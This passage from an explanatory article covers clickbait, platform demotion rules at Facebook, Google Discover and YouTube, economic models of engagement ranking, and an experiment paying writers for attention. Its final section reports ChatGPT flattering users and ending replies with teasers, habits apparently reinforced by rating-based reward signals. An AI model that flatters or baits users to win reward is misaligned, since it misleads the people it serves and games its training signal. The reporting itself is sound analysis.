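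Chiou and Tucker also found an average fall of 14%, but their estimate was significant only at the 10% level, a weaker standard than the usual 5%. They also give the fall as 24%, which is an arithmetic error, since 1 minus 0.86 is 0.14.

The next table shows three of the paper's estimates as percentages. The ranges are approximate 95% confidence intervals, calculated from its standard errors.

| Period | Change in visits from Facebook relative to Twitter | 95% range |
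|---|---|---|
| After the demotion of engagement bait | −14% | −27% to +1% |
| October to November 2017, before the demotion | −20% | −39% to +6% |
| After the January 2018 change favoring friends and family | −4% | −19% to +14% |

The second row checks whether Facebook referrals were already falling relative to Twitter's, in which case the December result might only continue that trend. The estimate was not statistically significant, which Chiou and Tucker found reassuring. But it is a larger fall than the one they attribute to the demotion, and with only two months of earlier data, the check could easily miss a real trend. They add that their results hold without October, although this leaves November as the only month before the change.

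Another problem is that the analysis counts all of December as "after", although Facebook announced the demotion on December 18. More than half of that month's visits therefore came before the demotion began.

The loss was concentrated among the youngest quarter of sites, which fell by an estimated 37% or so relative to Twitter. Chiou and Tucker found no statistically clear effect on the other three quarters. They suggest that newer sites, with fewer loyal readers, relied more on engagement bait. This is plausible, but they did not examine the sites' posts, so they could not tell which sites had used it.

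Some sites seem to have recovered quickly. Chiou and Tucker split the sample by a score for search engine optimization (designing pages to rank well in search results), which they treated as a sign of technical skill. Among sites with above-median scores, visits from Facebook fell in December and returned to their earlier level in January. The lower-scoring sites showed no such recovery. Chiou and Tucker think the skilled sites either replaced engagement bait with something equally effective or found another way to game the ranking.

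The first explanation could be compliance or substitution, depending on the replacement, and the second would clearly be substitution. The data contain only visits, so they can't distinguish between them. The recovery also came while Facebook was introducing its stricter Page penalties. Publishers may have adapted in time to avoid them, as Facebook intended, but an unusual December would have produced the same pattern.

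Chiou and Tucker also report that people logged off from Facebook about 20% less often, relative to Twitter, after the demotion, which they interpret as a sign that people liked the feed better. The result is based on only 12 observations, one for each of two platforms in each of six months, and their model fits nine parameters to them. Any other event that affected either platform that December could explain the difference.

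### LittleThings and the closures of 2018

LittleThings is the best-known case of a publisher that closed after a change at Facebook. It began as a pet-supplies shop and grew by sharing inspirational stories about people and animals, mainly with middle-aged women. It reached more than 50 million monthly visitors within three years, and Facebook presented it to other companies as a success.

LittleThings had complied with the clickbait rules by putting more information into its curiosity-gap headlines after the 2016 update, according to Digiday's *Live by the algorithm, die by the algorithm*. It also tested its posts thoroughly and used "dark posts", which only selected followers could see, to promote popular medical stories without advertisers noticing. Joe Speiser, the founder, said in May 2016, "As long as you constantly pivot within the Facebook ecosystem, you'll be fine." When Facebook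 began to favor live video, LittleThings built a studio for it, and in 2017 doubled its budget to make 13 shows.

LittleThings announced its closure on February 27, 2018, with the loss of about 100 jobs. In a memo quoted by Wang (2018) in *For social publisher LittleThings, Facebook's prioritization of friends/family content over publishers*, its managers blamed Facebook's January change for a 75% fall in unpaid traffic. They had been trying to sell the company since November and had received several offers by early February. In another passage, quoted by Media Marketing, they said the buyers had withdrawn, leaving LittleThings at risk of breaching the conditions of its bank loans.

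Whether Facebook alone caused the closure is disputed. Publishers in general lost much less traffic. The Shorenstein Center's *Facebook Friends?* cites Chartbeat data showing a 6% fall in Facebook traffic to publishers in the first weeks of 2018, and Chiou and Tucker found no measurable effect of the January change on news sites. But a few companies could still have lost far more than the average. Digiday's *Viral publishers see sharp engagement drops on Facebook* reported steep falls in likes, shares and comments at ViralNova, Distractify and several similar sites, so LittleThings' account of its traffic is credible.

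Advertising buyers who spoke to Digiday disagreed about why LittleThings failed. One blamed the January change entirely, while another said the company was too similar to older and stronger lifestyle publishers. LittleThings earned less than 10% of its revenue from advertising it sold directly. Most of the rest came from automated advertising, which fell along with the audience. The company also had debts. With cash in reserve, it might have survived long enough to find readers elsewhere.

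The size of the loss is less certain because Speiser's later account, in Business Insider's *Startup founder says he lost his company and $100 million* (2022), puts the drop in unpaid traffic at 90% rather than 75%. Business Insider's *LittleThings is coming back* reported that after the closure RockYou, a mobile games company, had bought the brand, rehired 25 of its staff, and planned to rebuild it without relying on Facebook.

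None of this shows that demoting clickbait drove LittleThings out of business. The company survived the 2016 classifier by changing its headlines, and the update it blamed for its closure reduced publishers' reach whether or not they used clickbait. The memo mentions "especially large setbacks" in August 2017, the month Facebook acted against fake videos, but does not connect the two. Rare, a conservative news site owned by Cox Media, announced its closure soon after LittleThings did. Columbia Journalism Review's *Another news site that relied on Facebook shuts down* (2018) linked that closure, too, to the latest feed changes rather than to a clickbait rule.

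Other publishers kept going by looking for readers elsewhere. Business Insider reported that LADbible, a British publisher of funny videos, turned to Instagram and Snapchat after its reach on Facebook fell. According to Gizmodo, many large publishers responded to their losses by trying to game other algorithms, such as Google's search ranking.

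## 2018 to 2026: Platform rules and headlines since the classifiers

On January 11, 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would prioritize what friends and family shared and show less unpaid material from publishers and brands, according to Fortune's *Mark Zuckerberg Promises to Make Your Facebook Feed ‘More Meaningful’* (2018). LittleThings blamed this change for its closure. The change affected what publishers could gain from a headline, though it was not a rule against clickbait. In *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here’s What’s Changing*, Mosseri (2018), the head of News Feed, described the aim as a feed "more about connecting with people and less about consuming media in isolation".

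Facebook's software would now predict which posts people might want to discuss with their friends and rank those posts higher. Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Facebook overhauls news feed to prioritise family and friends* quotes Mosseri as saying Facebook wanted posts that "inspire back-and-forth discussion".

The change made predicted discussion a new proxy, and it probably made withholding information less profitable, because a vague headline gives friends little to discuss until they have opened the article. But anger starts discussions easily, and people were already sharing rage bait far more often than ordinary headlines. A publisher that wanted to keep its reach had a reason to provoke readers instead of teasing them. This is an inference from publishers' incentives, not a measurement of what they did.

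Zuckerberg expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result. On January 31 he reported that use had fallen by "roughly 50 million hours every day". *People Spend Less Time on Facebook After News Feed Changes* (Huddleston, 2018) attributes the fall to the new ranking. Facebook had about 1.4 billion daily users, so each spent around two minutes less per day on average. The figure came 20 days after the announcement and may partly reflect earlier changes to the feed. Still, Facebook was willing to accept a fall in one of its main measures of success, which it had not needed to do when it demoted individual headlines.

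### Meta's list of demoted posts

Facebook kept demoting clickbait under the new ranking. In September 2021 it published a list of the kinds of posts it demotes, announcing it in *Sharing Our Content Distribution Guidelines* (2021). Clickbait was still on the list in 2026.

Meta's *Clickbait Links* defines clickbait as posts that lure people into clicking a link by creating misleading expectations about what it leads to. Publishers can do this by withholding information or using sensational phrases, and Meta's examples still include "You won't believe...". Meta also mentions words in capitals and too many exclamation marks. The definition covers both the post and the article's headline, so a publisher can't avoid it by moving the tease into the text above the link.

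In 2022 Meta applied the same idea to video. BetaNews' *Meta is clamping down on irritating 'watchbait' videos on Facebook* (2022) quotes the company's definition of "watchbait", which includes withholding key information, sensationalizing, and misleading viewers about what a video is. Meta would look for these tactics in the text, the thumbnail and the video itself. This covered videos that the headline classifiers could miss, such as one that promises a surprise in its opening seconds and delays it until the end but has no suspicious words in its title.

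The penalty for clickbait remains demotion. According to Meta's *Types of Content We Demote*, the size of the demotion can depend on how often the poster has broken the rules before and how confident the software is in its prediction. Meta does not publish the formula. As an illustration, if Facebook cut a post's reach by the probability that it is clickbait, a clickbait headline that would bring 2,000 visits before any penalty would bring 400 if the software were 80% sure and 1,400 if it were 30% sure. If a plain headline would bring 1,000 visits, the publisher would gain from clickbait whenever the software was less than 50% sure, and so would have a reason to write clickbait that doesn't look like clickbait. Under the same formula, an honest headline wrongly given a 30% probability would lose 300 of its 1,000 visits, which is less harsh than a full penalty.

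The rest of the list has become much shorter. Meta's *Content Distribution Guidelines*, a log of changes, lists 23 guidelines removed between March 2022 and July 2025, 14 of them in July 2025. In some cases, another rule already covered the behavior, or Meta had switched to demoting posts only for users who seemed to dislike them. In others, Meta said it no longer reduced the distribution of such posts.

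Several of the guidelines Meta dropped concerned what readers found after clicking. In September 2022 it removed the one on low-quality browsing experiences. In July 2025 it removed those on ad farms (sites that exist mainly to show advertisements), sites with little original content, and "click-gap", which applied to sites that drew far more clicks from Facebook than their standing on the rest of the web would suggest. A site that puts an informative headline on a copied article surrounded by advertisements is therefore less likely to break a published guideline than it was in 2021. Quartz argued in 2016 that this kind of page was the real clickbait. Facebook may still rank such sites lower because its system predicts how long each user will stay on a page, but publishers cannot read and follow those predictions as they could a published rule.

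Facebook's Community Standards set out what it bans, and Meta also demotes posts that its software identifies as likely to violate them. Meta revised that demotion in December 2024 to reflect its approach to spam, and in July 2025 it dropped a separate guideline for Pages that it predicted to be spam.

### Google Discover

Discover is a feed of articles and videos that Google shows to people who have not searched for anything. It appears in the Google app, on Google's mobile home page and in Chrome. Rijo (2026) reports in *Explaining Google Discover* that Discover drives two-thirds of Google clicks, presumably clicks to publishers. So publishers who lost readers on Facebook came to depend on another personalized feed.

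Google treats previews that promise something the article lacks more severely than previews that withhold information. Its *Discover content policies* prohibit previews that mislead people into engaging by "promising details which aren't reflected in the underlying content". Google may remove the article from Discover, and a site that breaks the rules repeatedly or egregiously may lose its eligibility. Site owners may see a notice of the action in Search Console, Google's tool for managing how a site appears in search. This means a publisher can learn that it has broken a rule, which was not true of Facebook's 2017 action against fake videos.

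Google addresses withholding instead in its advice on how to get into Discover. It revised this advice in February 2026 to mention clickbait and sensationalism by name, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Revises Discover Guidelines Alongside Core Update*. Momentic's *Google updates its Get on Discover recommendations* reproduces the new wording, which advises against misleading or exaggerated details in titles, snippets or images, and against "withholding crucial information required to understand what the content is about". The quoted phrase is very close to Facebook's 2016 definition. Articles that follow the advice are more likely to appear, but ignoring it isn't in itself a violation.

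On February 5, 2026, Google also changed how Discover ranks content. Google (2026) listed "reducing sensational content and clickbait" as one of the update's three aims, along with showing more local content and more articles from sites with expertise in their subject. The update began with English-language users in the United States. Search Engine Land's *Google February 2026 Discover core update is now complete* (2026) reported that the rollout took 21 days and that the update was the first Google had announced for Discover alone.

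Google said people in its tests found the new feed more useful and worthwhile, but it gave no figures and did not explain how it identified clickbait. Publishers would have had trouble learning from the change. A London site that lost American readers that month might have lost them because it was too sensational or just because Google preferred local sites.

Google has since added checks aimed at AI slop, or low-quality AI-generated material produced in bulk. *Google Brings Search's AI Slop Signals To Discover* (Southern, 2026) describes Google slides, according to which Discover uses both signals developed for Google's search engine and an eligibility check that filters out policy violations and low-quality content.

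### YouTube

YouTube's rule covers videos that don't contain what their title or thumbnail promises. In December 2024, YouTube (2024) announced stricter enforcement against "egregious clickbait", especially in videos about breaking news and current events. One example was a video titled as if the president had resigned that did not discuss a resignation. Enforcement would start in India. To give creators time to adjust, YouTube would at first remove such videos without issuing a strike, its formal mark against a channel. In a policy update the next month, YouTube said more countries would follow.

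In May 2026, YouTube's *Spam, deceptive practices and scams policies* still prohibited "misleading metadata or thumbnails". By July, YouTube's *Spam Policy* called this offense "malicious clickbait" and gave the example of a title that offers a full sports match on a video that shows only a clip. Malice is hard to judge from a title, so the mismatch between title and video probably matters more in practice.

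The penalties are heavier than demotion. YouTube can remove the video, issue a warning or a strike, stop a channel from earning money, or terminate the channel. Three strikes within 90 days can lead to termination. Unlike the threshold Facebook used for Pages in 2016, this one is public, so creators know how close they are to it, but they can also plan around it. A channel that received a strike every 46 days would get about eight a year without ever having three within 90 days, although YouTube can terminate a channel without waiting for three strikes.

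In December 2025, YouTube shut down Screen Culture and KH Studio after a lighter penalty failed. The two channels had used AI to make fake movie trailers and had well over a billion views between them. According to TheWrap's *YouTube Terminates 2 Channels Over Fake AI Movie Trailers*, YouTube had earlier suspended both from the program that pays creators. They made the corrections needed to get back in, then "reverted to clear violations" of the rules on spam and misleading metadata.

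YouTube also limits which videos can earn money. In July 2026 it clarified that creators can't earn from content that seems designed to shock or surprise people just for views, or that uses misleading imagery, such as realistic pictures of a celebrity death that didn't happen. Tubefilter's *YouTube clarifies that creators can’t monetize “generic or repetitive content”* (2026) says YouTube already refused to pay for such videos and had only made its explanation clearer. Withholding payment can deter publishers like the Dutch junk news sites, which wanted clicks for the advertising revenue, but it would do less to deter someone who wants attention for a political cause.

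YouTube is testing a way for some creators to correct spam violations before losing their channels (Hutchinson, 2026, *YouTube is testing new fixes for spam violations*). In the experiment, YouTube locks a channel for 30 days instead of terminating it at once. The owner can't upload during that time but can edit or delete the offending videos, appeal, or delete every video to save the channel.

YouTube is less strict than Facebook about engagement bait. It lets creators ask viewers to like, comment or subscribe, but objects when a channel offers rewards for engagement or tries to force it by posting simple polls several times a day.

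### Which headlines each rule covers

The next table compares the rules as they stood in 2026.

| Rule | What the platform judges | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's rule on clickbait links | The post and headline, for misleading expectations about the article | Demotion |
| Discover's policy on misleading previews | The title, snippet and image, compared with the page | Removal from Discover, or loss of eligibility for the whole site |
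| Discover's advice on clickbait | The title, snippet and image, for exaggeration or withheld information | A lower chance of appearing |
| YouTube's rule on malicious clickbait | The title, thumbnail, description and imagery, compared with the video | Removal, warning or strike, lost income, or termination |

None of these rules covers what people do after clicking. Platforms can still use that behavior in ranking, but a publisher doesn't break a rule just because its readers leave quickly.

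The red-carpet headline, which concealed who had tripped, shows how much the rules differ. Suppose the article names the celebrity and describes the fall. Meta would demote the post for withholding information, and Google would advise against the headline. But the headline would not break Discover's policy on misleading previews, because the page contains everything it promised, and YouTube would allow a video with the same title. The headline "Apples Are Actually Bad For You?!" is riskier on Discover because the article does not support it. YouTube might still allow it, since an exaggerated claim about apples is much less misleading than advertising a match and showing a clip.

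The harsher penalties apply to narrower definitions, which is sensible because labelers and classifiers often disagree. Wrongly terminating a channel may end the owner's business, a greater harm than the loss of some readers when a platform wrongly demotes an honest headline. Withholding information from headlines, the original complaint against Upworthy, therefore carries the lightest penalties.

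### Long-run changes in headlines

Headlines at many news outlets have moved toward the style that did well in Upworthy's tests. Nickl, Moussaïd and Lorenz-Spreen (2025) analyzed about 40 million headlines that English-language outlets published online over roughly two decades. Headlines became longer and more negative, and not only at outlets with low journalistic standards. Length and negative words were both associated with more clicks at Upworthy, so the trend is consistent with editors elsewhere learning from click data. But neither feature is clickbait in itself, since a long headline can reveal the whole story and a negative one may simply report bad news.

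Shin and colleagues sorted a much smaller sample of 568 Facebook headlines by the kind of bait they used, separating information bait from rage bait. The distinction matters for measuring the effect of Facebook's rules, because the total amount of clickbait could stay level while publishers replaced one kind with the other.

Neither study isolates the effect of a platform rule. Over two decades, publishers also gained better analytics, moved their readers to phones and lost much of their print revenue. Researchers can compare kinds of headlines in a sample sorted by type, but they can't tell from it what publishers would have written without the rule.

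The platforms' staggered rollouts allow a better comparison. Facebook's clickbait demotions reached Hindi five months before Indonesian. If withholding had become rarer in Hindi headlines during those months but not in Indonesian ones, the rule would be a likely cause. Google started with American users in 2026, and YouTube started in India, so similar comparisons are possible there. The comparison would work best for publishers who write mainly for one country, since an international publisher might change all its headlines at once.

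### Headlines written by AI

All of these rules assume that the publisher wrote the headline, but Google has been rewriting some headlines and repackaging publishers' stories. Columbia Journalism Review's *The identity crisis coming for news SEO* reports on the resulting conflict and quotes a cofounder of the industry newsletter WTF Is SEO? describing a growing feeling that Google is "not a partner but a competitor".

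A platform that rewrites headlines could remove clickbait instead of demoting it, for example by adding the name that the red-carpet headline left out. But it can also introduce errors. Suppose a publisher writes "New drug halves deaths from heart failure in mice" and the software drops the last two words to save space. The shorter headline exaggerates the finding, and readers will probably blame the publisher. Google's penalties for misleading previews wouldn't help, because they apply to sites. And if the platform kept whichever version drew the most clicks, it would be repeating Upworthy's tests on other people's stories.

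AI also makes those tests easier for publishers to run. A language model can draft 25 headlines in seconds, and a model like the one Ye and colleagues trained could then help narrow them down before readers see any.

Another Google experiment would make the headline less important. Sharma (2026), in *Google Discover now wants you to read and see less*, describes "Dive deeper", a button in Discover that opens an AI-generated overview of a topic instead of the publisher's page. The overview can include links to the original reporting. A reader who wants to know who tripped on the red carpet could find out from the overview without opening the article, so leaving the name out of the headline would not bring the publisher a visit. An honest publisher with an informative headline could lose the visit too.

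## 2024 to 2026: A model and an experiment on producers rewarded for attention

Records from real platforms rarely show how rewards for attention change what publishers write, because rules, rivals and readers change at the same time. Researchers can avoid this problem by controlling the rewards. In *Clickbait vs. Quality*, Nicole Immorlica, Meena Jagadeesan and Brendan Lucier worked out mathematically how creators would behave if a platform ranked posts by engagement. In *The Attention-Information Trade-Off* (2026), the economist Marta Serra-Garcia offered writers bonuses for different kinds of success and compared what they wrote.

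### Why quality and gaming rise together

In the model, at least two creators each make one post. Before any reader arrives, each creator chooses the post's quality, q, and its amount of gaming, g, which can both be high. Quality is effort that benefits readers, such as checking facts. Gaming is effort that raises engagement but makes the post worse for readers, such as writing a sensational title.

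The platform shows each reader the post with the highest engagement among those the reader would be willing to consume. The creator of that post receives a prize of 1 and the others receive nothing, but all of them have already paid their costs. In the simplest version of the model, the formulas are:

| Quantity | Formula |
|---|---|
| Engagement | q + g |
| Reader's utility (how much the reader benefits) | q − g/t + α |
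| Creator's cost | q + cg |

The symbol t is the reader's tolerance for tricks, and α is the value to the reader of a post that took no effort. A unit of quality takes 1 unit of effort and a unit of gaming takes c, which is at least 0 but less than 1. Both raise engagement equally, so gaming raises it with less effort. But readers leave if their utility is negative, which limits how much gaming a creator can use.

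If t is 1 and α is 0, readers stay as long as gaming does not exceed quality. A creator with a quality of 0.5 and gaming of 0.2 could lower quality to 0.4 and raise gaming to 0.3, which would keep engagement at 0.7 and reduce the cost. The creator can continue this exchange until both equal 0.35, when any further gaming would drive readers away. To increase engagement after that, the creator has to raise quality, which allows more gaming.

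Immorlica and colleagues therefore describe quality and gaming as complements, not substitutes. If all readers tolerate tricks equally, the best posts also contain the most tricks. If tolerance varies, this is true among posts aimed at the same group of readers but not necessarily across the whole feed. In Lischka and Garz's German data, likes and shares rose with clickbait only up to a point, which suggests a similar limit.

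Immorlica and colleagues tested the prediction on Twitter data that Milli and colleagues had collected for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). In that study, 1,730 people answered questions about the top ten tweets in their personalized timelines and the top ten in chronological order. Immorlica and colleagues measured gaming by participants' ratings of how angry a tweet's author seemed, and quality by the tweet's number of favorites (likes).

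Angrier tweets tended to have more favorites, but the correlations were weak. They ranged from 0.004 for nonpolitical tweets in chronological timelines, which was not statistically significant, to 0.138 for political tweets in the same timelines. Favorites are also a poor measure of quality, because they are a form of engagement and people may like a tweet for its anger. Many other emotions, including positive ones, also correlated positively with favorites, so the simplest explanation may be that emotional tweets get more likes, whatever their quality.

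### A worked equilibrium

With two creators, t = 1 and α = 0, each creator sets gaming equal to quality. A post of quality q costs (1 + c)q, and the higher-quality post wins. No fixed level of spending is stable, because if one creator always spent 0.6, the other could win every time by spending 0.61. The first would then want to spend either slightly more than 0.61 or nothing.

In equilibrium, each creator chooses a total cost at random, with every amount between 0 and 1 equally likely. Against such a rival, a creator whose cost is 0.3 wins 30% of the time, for an average prize of 0.3. The same holds for any cost between 0 and 1, so every choice breaks even and neither creator can gain by changing strategy alone.

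The reader gets the better of the two posts. The higher of two random numbers between 0 and 1 averages 2/3, so the winner spends 2/3 on average. Dividing by the cost per unit of quality gives the average quality that readers consume:

Average quality = (2/3) / (1 + c)

| Cost of a unit of gaming (c) | Average quality consumed | Share of spending that goes on tricks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0% |
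| 0.25 | 0.53 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 47% |

Making tricks more expensive therefore lowers quality. Competition determines how much the creators spend in total, and they still use as many tricks as readers will tolerate, so they have less money left for quality.

The fall in quality does not make readers worse off in this example, because gaming falls by the same amount and readers' utility is zero in every row. The fall matters only if quality has value beyond the reader's own satisfaction, for instance because accurate news helps people vote.

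Immorlica and colleagues suggest that platforms could raise quality by publishing their ranking rules, because creators would then waste less effort learning how to game them. Facebook did the opposite in 2017, when it chose not to notify publishers it had caught posting fake videos.

### Raising the cost of tricks or changing the ranking

The model does not imply that demoting clickbait lowers quality, because demotion changes what the platform rewards. If the platform in the worked example ranked by quality alone, creators would have no reason to use tricks and would spend everything on quality. The average would then be 0.67, whatever tricks cost.

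A headline classifier such as Facebook's moves the ranking in that direction. Suppose a perfect classifier lets the platform subtract d from a post's score for each unit of gaming, and so rank by q + (1 − d)g. A unit of quality still adds 1 to the score and costs 1, while a unit of gaming adds 1 − d and costs c. Gaming remains the cheaper way to raise the score as long as 1 − d is greater than c.

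If c is 0.5, a demotion penalty of 0.4 has no effect: creators still set gaming equal to quality, and average quality stays at 0.44. With a penalty of 0.6, gaming no longer benefits creators, so they stop, and average quality rises to 0.67. Real publishers differ in their costs, so quality would probably rise more gradually as the penalty increased.

In practice, a classifier changes the ranking by demoting the headlines it catches, and it may also make clickbait take more effort, because publishers have to reword their headlines to escape it. That extra effort could lower quality if the classifier is easy enough to evade that publishers keep using clickbait.

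Platforms often can't observe quality, but Immorlica and colleagues suggest that occasional feedback from users might be enough for a rough version of this ranking.

### Effects on engagement and welfare

In the worked example, a platform that earns money from engagement has no reason to rank by anything else. Engagement is twice quality, so it averages 1.33 when tricks take no effort and 0.89 when c is 0.5, compared with 0.67 under a ranking by quality. Immorlica and colleagues prove that ranking by engagement produces at least as much engagement as ranking by quality if all readers have the same tolerance for tricks.

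If readers differ in how many tricks they tolerate, ranking by engagement can lead creators to invest less in quality. A post with enough tricks to win tolerant readers drives the others away, while a milder post loses the tolerant readers to a rival with more tricks. Each creator therefore aims at one group. Immorlica and colleagues construct a case with two creators and free tricks, in which a creator who can expect to win only a tenth of the readers invests at most about a tenth of the prize in quality.

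Tricks make up for only some of the lost engagement. With a very large number of groups, the formulas give average engagement of at most about 0.62 when the platform ranks by engagement, compared with 0.67 when it ranks by quality. The difference is small and depends on a carefully chosen mix of readers. It proves that ranking by engagement, the platform's usual choice, can produce less engagement than ranking by quality, but not that this happens on any real platform.

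Readers' welfare can be lower than if the platform picked posts at random. Suppose tricks are free, all readers have the same tolerance, and a post made without effort is worth 0.5 to them. Under random selection, creators gain nothing from effort, so they make none and readers get 0.5. Under a ranking by engagement, creators make better posts but add tricks until readers are about to leave, which reduces readers' utility to zero.

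This result also depends on readers being alike. When Immorlica and colleagues modeled two groups of readers, engagement ranking served them better than random selection in some cases and worse in others.

### When readers cannot judge before clicking

All these results assume that readers know how much they will benefit from a post before they consume it, which Immorlica and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. The assumption suits an offensive tweet, which people can judge almost at once, but clickbait works because readers can't judge the article until they have clicked.

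Removing the assumption can reverse the conclusion about costs. Suppose readers in the worked example click on whatever the platform shows them and learn its quality only afterward, while the platform still counts the click. Creators no longer need quality to keep readers from leaving, so they put everything into tricks as long as c is below 1. Quality is already zero, so raising c can't lower it. Raising c reduces the number of tricks, and once c exceeds 1, creators switch to quality.

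For platforms that count clicks, Immorlica and colleagues offer a different interpretation, in which readers with negative utility leave the platform. That might restrain clickbait in the long run, but a reader who quits Facebook leaves every publisher there. Each publisher would bear only a small part of the loss its own clickbait caused, so it would have little reason to stop.

*Bandits Meet Mechanism Design to Combat Clickbait in Online Recommendation* (Kleine Buening, Saha and colleagues, 2023) presents a model in which a post's value becomes visible only after a click. Each producer has a post of fixed value and chooses its click rate, for example by exaggerating the title. Producers want as many clicks as possible, while the platform wants both clicks and a click rate that matches the post's value.

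In the model's main example, the platform's ideal click rate for a post is 1.1 times the post's value, which is measured on a scale from 0 to 1. A post worth 0.7 should have a click rate of 77%, which allows some promotion. If the platform simply recommends the most valuable post, its producer has an incentive to push the click rate to 100%. This happens even if the platform knows every post's value in advance, so better information alone doesn't solve the problem.

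Kleine Buening and colleagues propose adding a threat of removal. The platform recommends the posts that seem most valuable, but permanently drops any post whose click rate clearly differs from the ideal for its value. It allows for uncertainty in its estimates of click rate and value, so an honest producer's post is very unlikely to be dropped by chance.

They simulated four producers who adjusted their click rates over 20 periods of 50,000 recommendations each. Under a standard learning method, all four kept their click rates close to 100%. Under the new rule, the producer of the best post moved close to the ideal rate, while the others exaggerated more. The platform recommends weaker posts less often, so it has less data to catch their producers exaggerating, and those producers have less to lose.

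Facebook's 2014 update similarly compared clicks with what followed them, but it demoted posts instead of banning them. The simulated platform has a large advantage over Facebook because it observes a direct, if noisy, measure of each post's value after the click, while Facebook had to infer value from reactions and the time readers spent away from the site. The model cannot predict whether the threat of a ban would lead publishers to write better articles, because it treats each post's value as fixed.

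### What writers changed when they earned bonuses for attention

Serra-Garcia recruited 149 freelancers from the services marketplace Fiverr who specialized in social media or research writing. Each agreed to summarize four scientific articles for the general public, with a headline and three sentences per article. The eight articles in the study concerned cancer, sleep, vaccines or climate. Writers received one or two pages about each article, including the abstract and a press release.

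She divided the writers into three groups and paid each writer about $19, with a possible $5 bonus. Writers in the first group were asked to inform readers, and earned the bonus if a reader correctly answered questions about the research. Those in the second were asked to make readers want to know more, and earned it if a reader chose to read further. Those in the third were asked to get as many shares as possible, and earned it if a reader thought the summary would be among the most shared. Any difference between the groups therefore reflects both the instructions and the bonus.

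Coders split the 595 summaries into separate statements and checked each against the source material, without knowing which group the writer was in. The next table gives the results for writers and readers. The figures for the second and third groups are approximate because they are the first group's averages plus Serra-Garcia's estimated effects.

| | Bonus for informing | Bonus for clicks | Bonus for expected shares |
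|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate statements per summary | 4.3 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Statements not found in the source | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Correct answers from the summary alone | 57% | 52% | 50% |
| Readers who chose to read more | 20% | 25% | 24% |
| Correct answers across all readers | 62% | 59% | 56% |

Statements that misreported the source or left out something important remained rare, at 0.35 to 0.39 per summary in all three groups. An overall accuracy index still fell by 0.31 standard deviations with the bonus for clicks and 0.38 with the bonus for shares, because writers replaced accurate details with other material. They wrote more about why a topic mattered and less about how scientists had studied it. For example, 48% of the informing group's summaries described who or what the scientists had studied, compared with 39% and 34% in the other groups.

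In Facebook's terms, paying these writers for attention led them to withhold information more than to exaggerate. In one of the studies, a compound in broccoli slowed cancer growth in mice. In UC San Diego's *Missing Information Can Misinform*, Serra-Garcia asks why writers can't add the words "in mice" and suggests that fewer people might click if they did.

The finding that attention incentives add no falsehoods needs qualification. Coders compared statements only with the source, so they counted a claim that did not appear there as new, not false. In a separate analysis, 29% of the informing group's summaries drew a conclusion that the research did not support, such as telling readers to change their diet because of a correlation. The bonus for shares raised this figure by 12 percentage points, although the increase fell just short of statistical significance. Some of the new material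 was therefore misleading even though it did not misquote the source.

The writers were also not journalists with reputations to protect, and knowing they were in a study may have made them more careful. Each wrote only a few summaries, whereas a publisher that tests headlines every day could learn which omissions attract clicks.

### Readers who clicked and readers who did not

Serra-Garcia showed the summaries to 3,743 people across several experiments. Some saw only the summaries and answered four questions about each article. Summaries by writers with a bonus for clicks lowered the rate of correct answers by 5.5 percentage points, and those by writers with a bonus for shares lowered it by 6.8 points. The drop was largest for the question about who or what the scientists had studied, from 51% correct to 38%.

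Other participants could click to read the same one or two pages that the writers had received. Those who clicked learned much more, and answered about 80% of the questions correctly if they could consult the material. The bonus for clicks led an extra 5 readers in 100 to click, but the 75 who still did not click knew less than they would have from an informative summary.

In the table, clicking raises a reader's score from about 57% to 82%. Out of 100 readers, the 5 additional clickers therefore gain 25 points each, or 125 in total, while the 75 who don't click lose 5.5 points each, or about 410. The average reader loses nearly 3 points, which is close to the 2.8 that Serra-Garcia measured. By the same arithmetic, the click rate would have to rise from 20% to about 34% for the gains to offset the losses.

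The 2.8-point loss was only marginally significant, and the loss with the bonus for shares was 6.2 points. Both shrank to about 2.5 points when participants had to answer from memory, mainly because people forgot many of the details from the informative summaries. Serra-Garcia calls the overall losses small. That is fair for answers from memory, which are closer to what people take away from a feed, but the 6.2-point loss is nearly as large as the loss from reading the summaries alone. Her earlier version, *The Attention–Information Tradeoff* (2025), reported no significant overall loss with the bonus for clicks, so that loss is less settled than the fall in knowledge among people who read only the summary.

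The experiment also favored clickbait by sending every click to detailed, reliable material, however the writer had promoted it. On a real feed, a click may lead to a copied article surrounded by advertisements, and the extra readers clickbait attracts might learn nothing.

Readers who saw only the summaries could also form wrong beliefs. In a further experiment with 501 people, summaries by writers who earned a bonus for clicks made participants more likely to think that doctors officially recommended the behavior described, and to intend to adopt or encourage it. The bonus for shares had no significant effect. Serra-Garcia chose click-bonus summaries that had drawn more clicks than most, and informative ones from which readers had learned more than usual. The comparison therefore applies to a feed that promotes successful clickbait, but it probably overstates the difference between typical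 summaries. Even after reading informative summaries, at least half of participants wrongly believed that doctors recommended the diet changes and rocking beds in the studies.

These results show a harm that Facebook could not measure with its 2014 signals. If a person concludes from a headline that broccoli cures cancer and scrolls past without clicking, nothing in those signals shows that they misunderstood.

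Serra-Garcia also had GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model, write 360 summaries. When told to inform, it averaged 5.4 statements per summary, of which 5.2 were accurate. Instructions to attract clicks or shares reduced the number of accurate statements, but by less than among the freelancers, and GPT-3.5 did not replace them with material from outside the source. UC San Diego concludes that the objective matters more than who writes the summary. However, GPT-3.5 was following written instructions, and the experiment did not test what a model would learn if training rewarded it for clicks.

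## 2025 and 2026: Flattery and teaser endings in ChatGPT

GPT-3.5 wrote for attention in Serra-Garcia's experiment because she told it to. A chatbot can also pick up such habits without instruction if they raise the scores used to train it. Users of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, have complained about two such habits. In April 2025 it began to flatter people, praising or agreeing with them more than was warranted, which researchers call sycophancy. In March 2026 many of its replies had teaser endings, closing lines that hint at withheld information to get the user to send another message.

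### How ratings become a reward signal

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) outlines the company's training process. OpenAI first trains a base model on ideal responses written by people or by existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, the responses receive scores, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind that scored well. Some of these scores, called reward signals, reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful or safe, and others reflect whether users like it.

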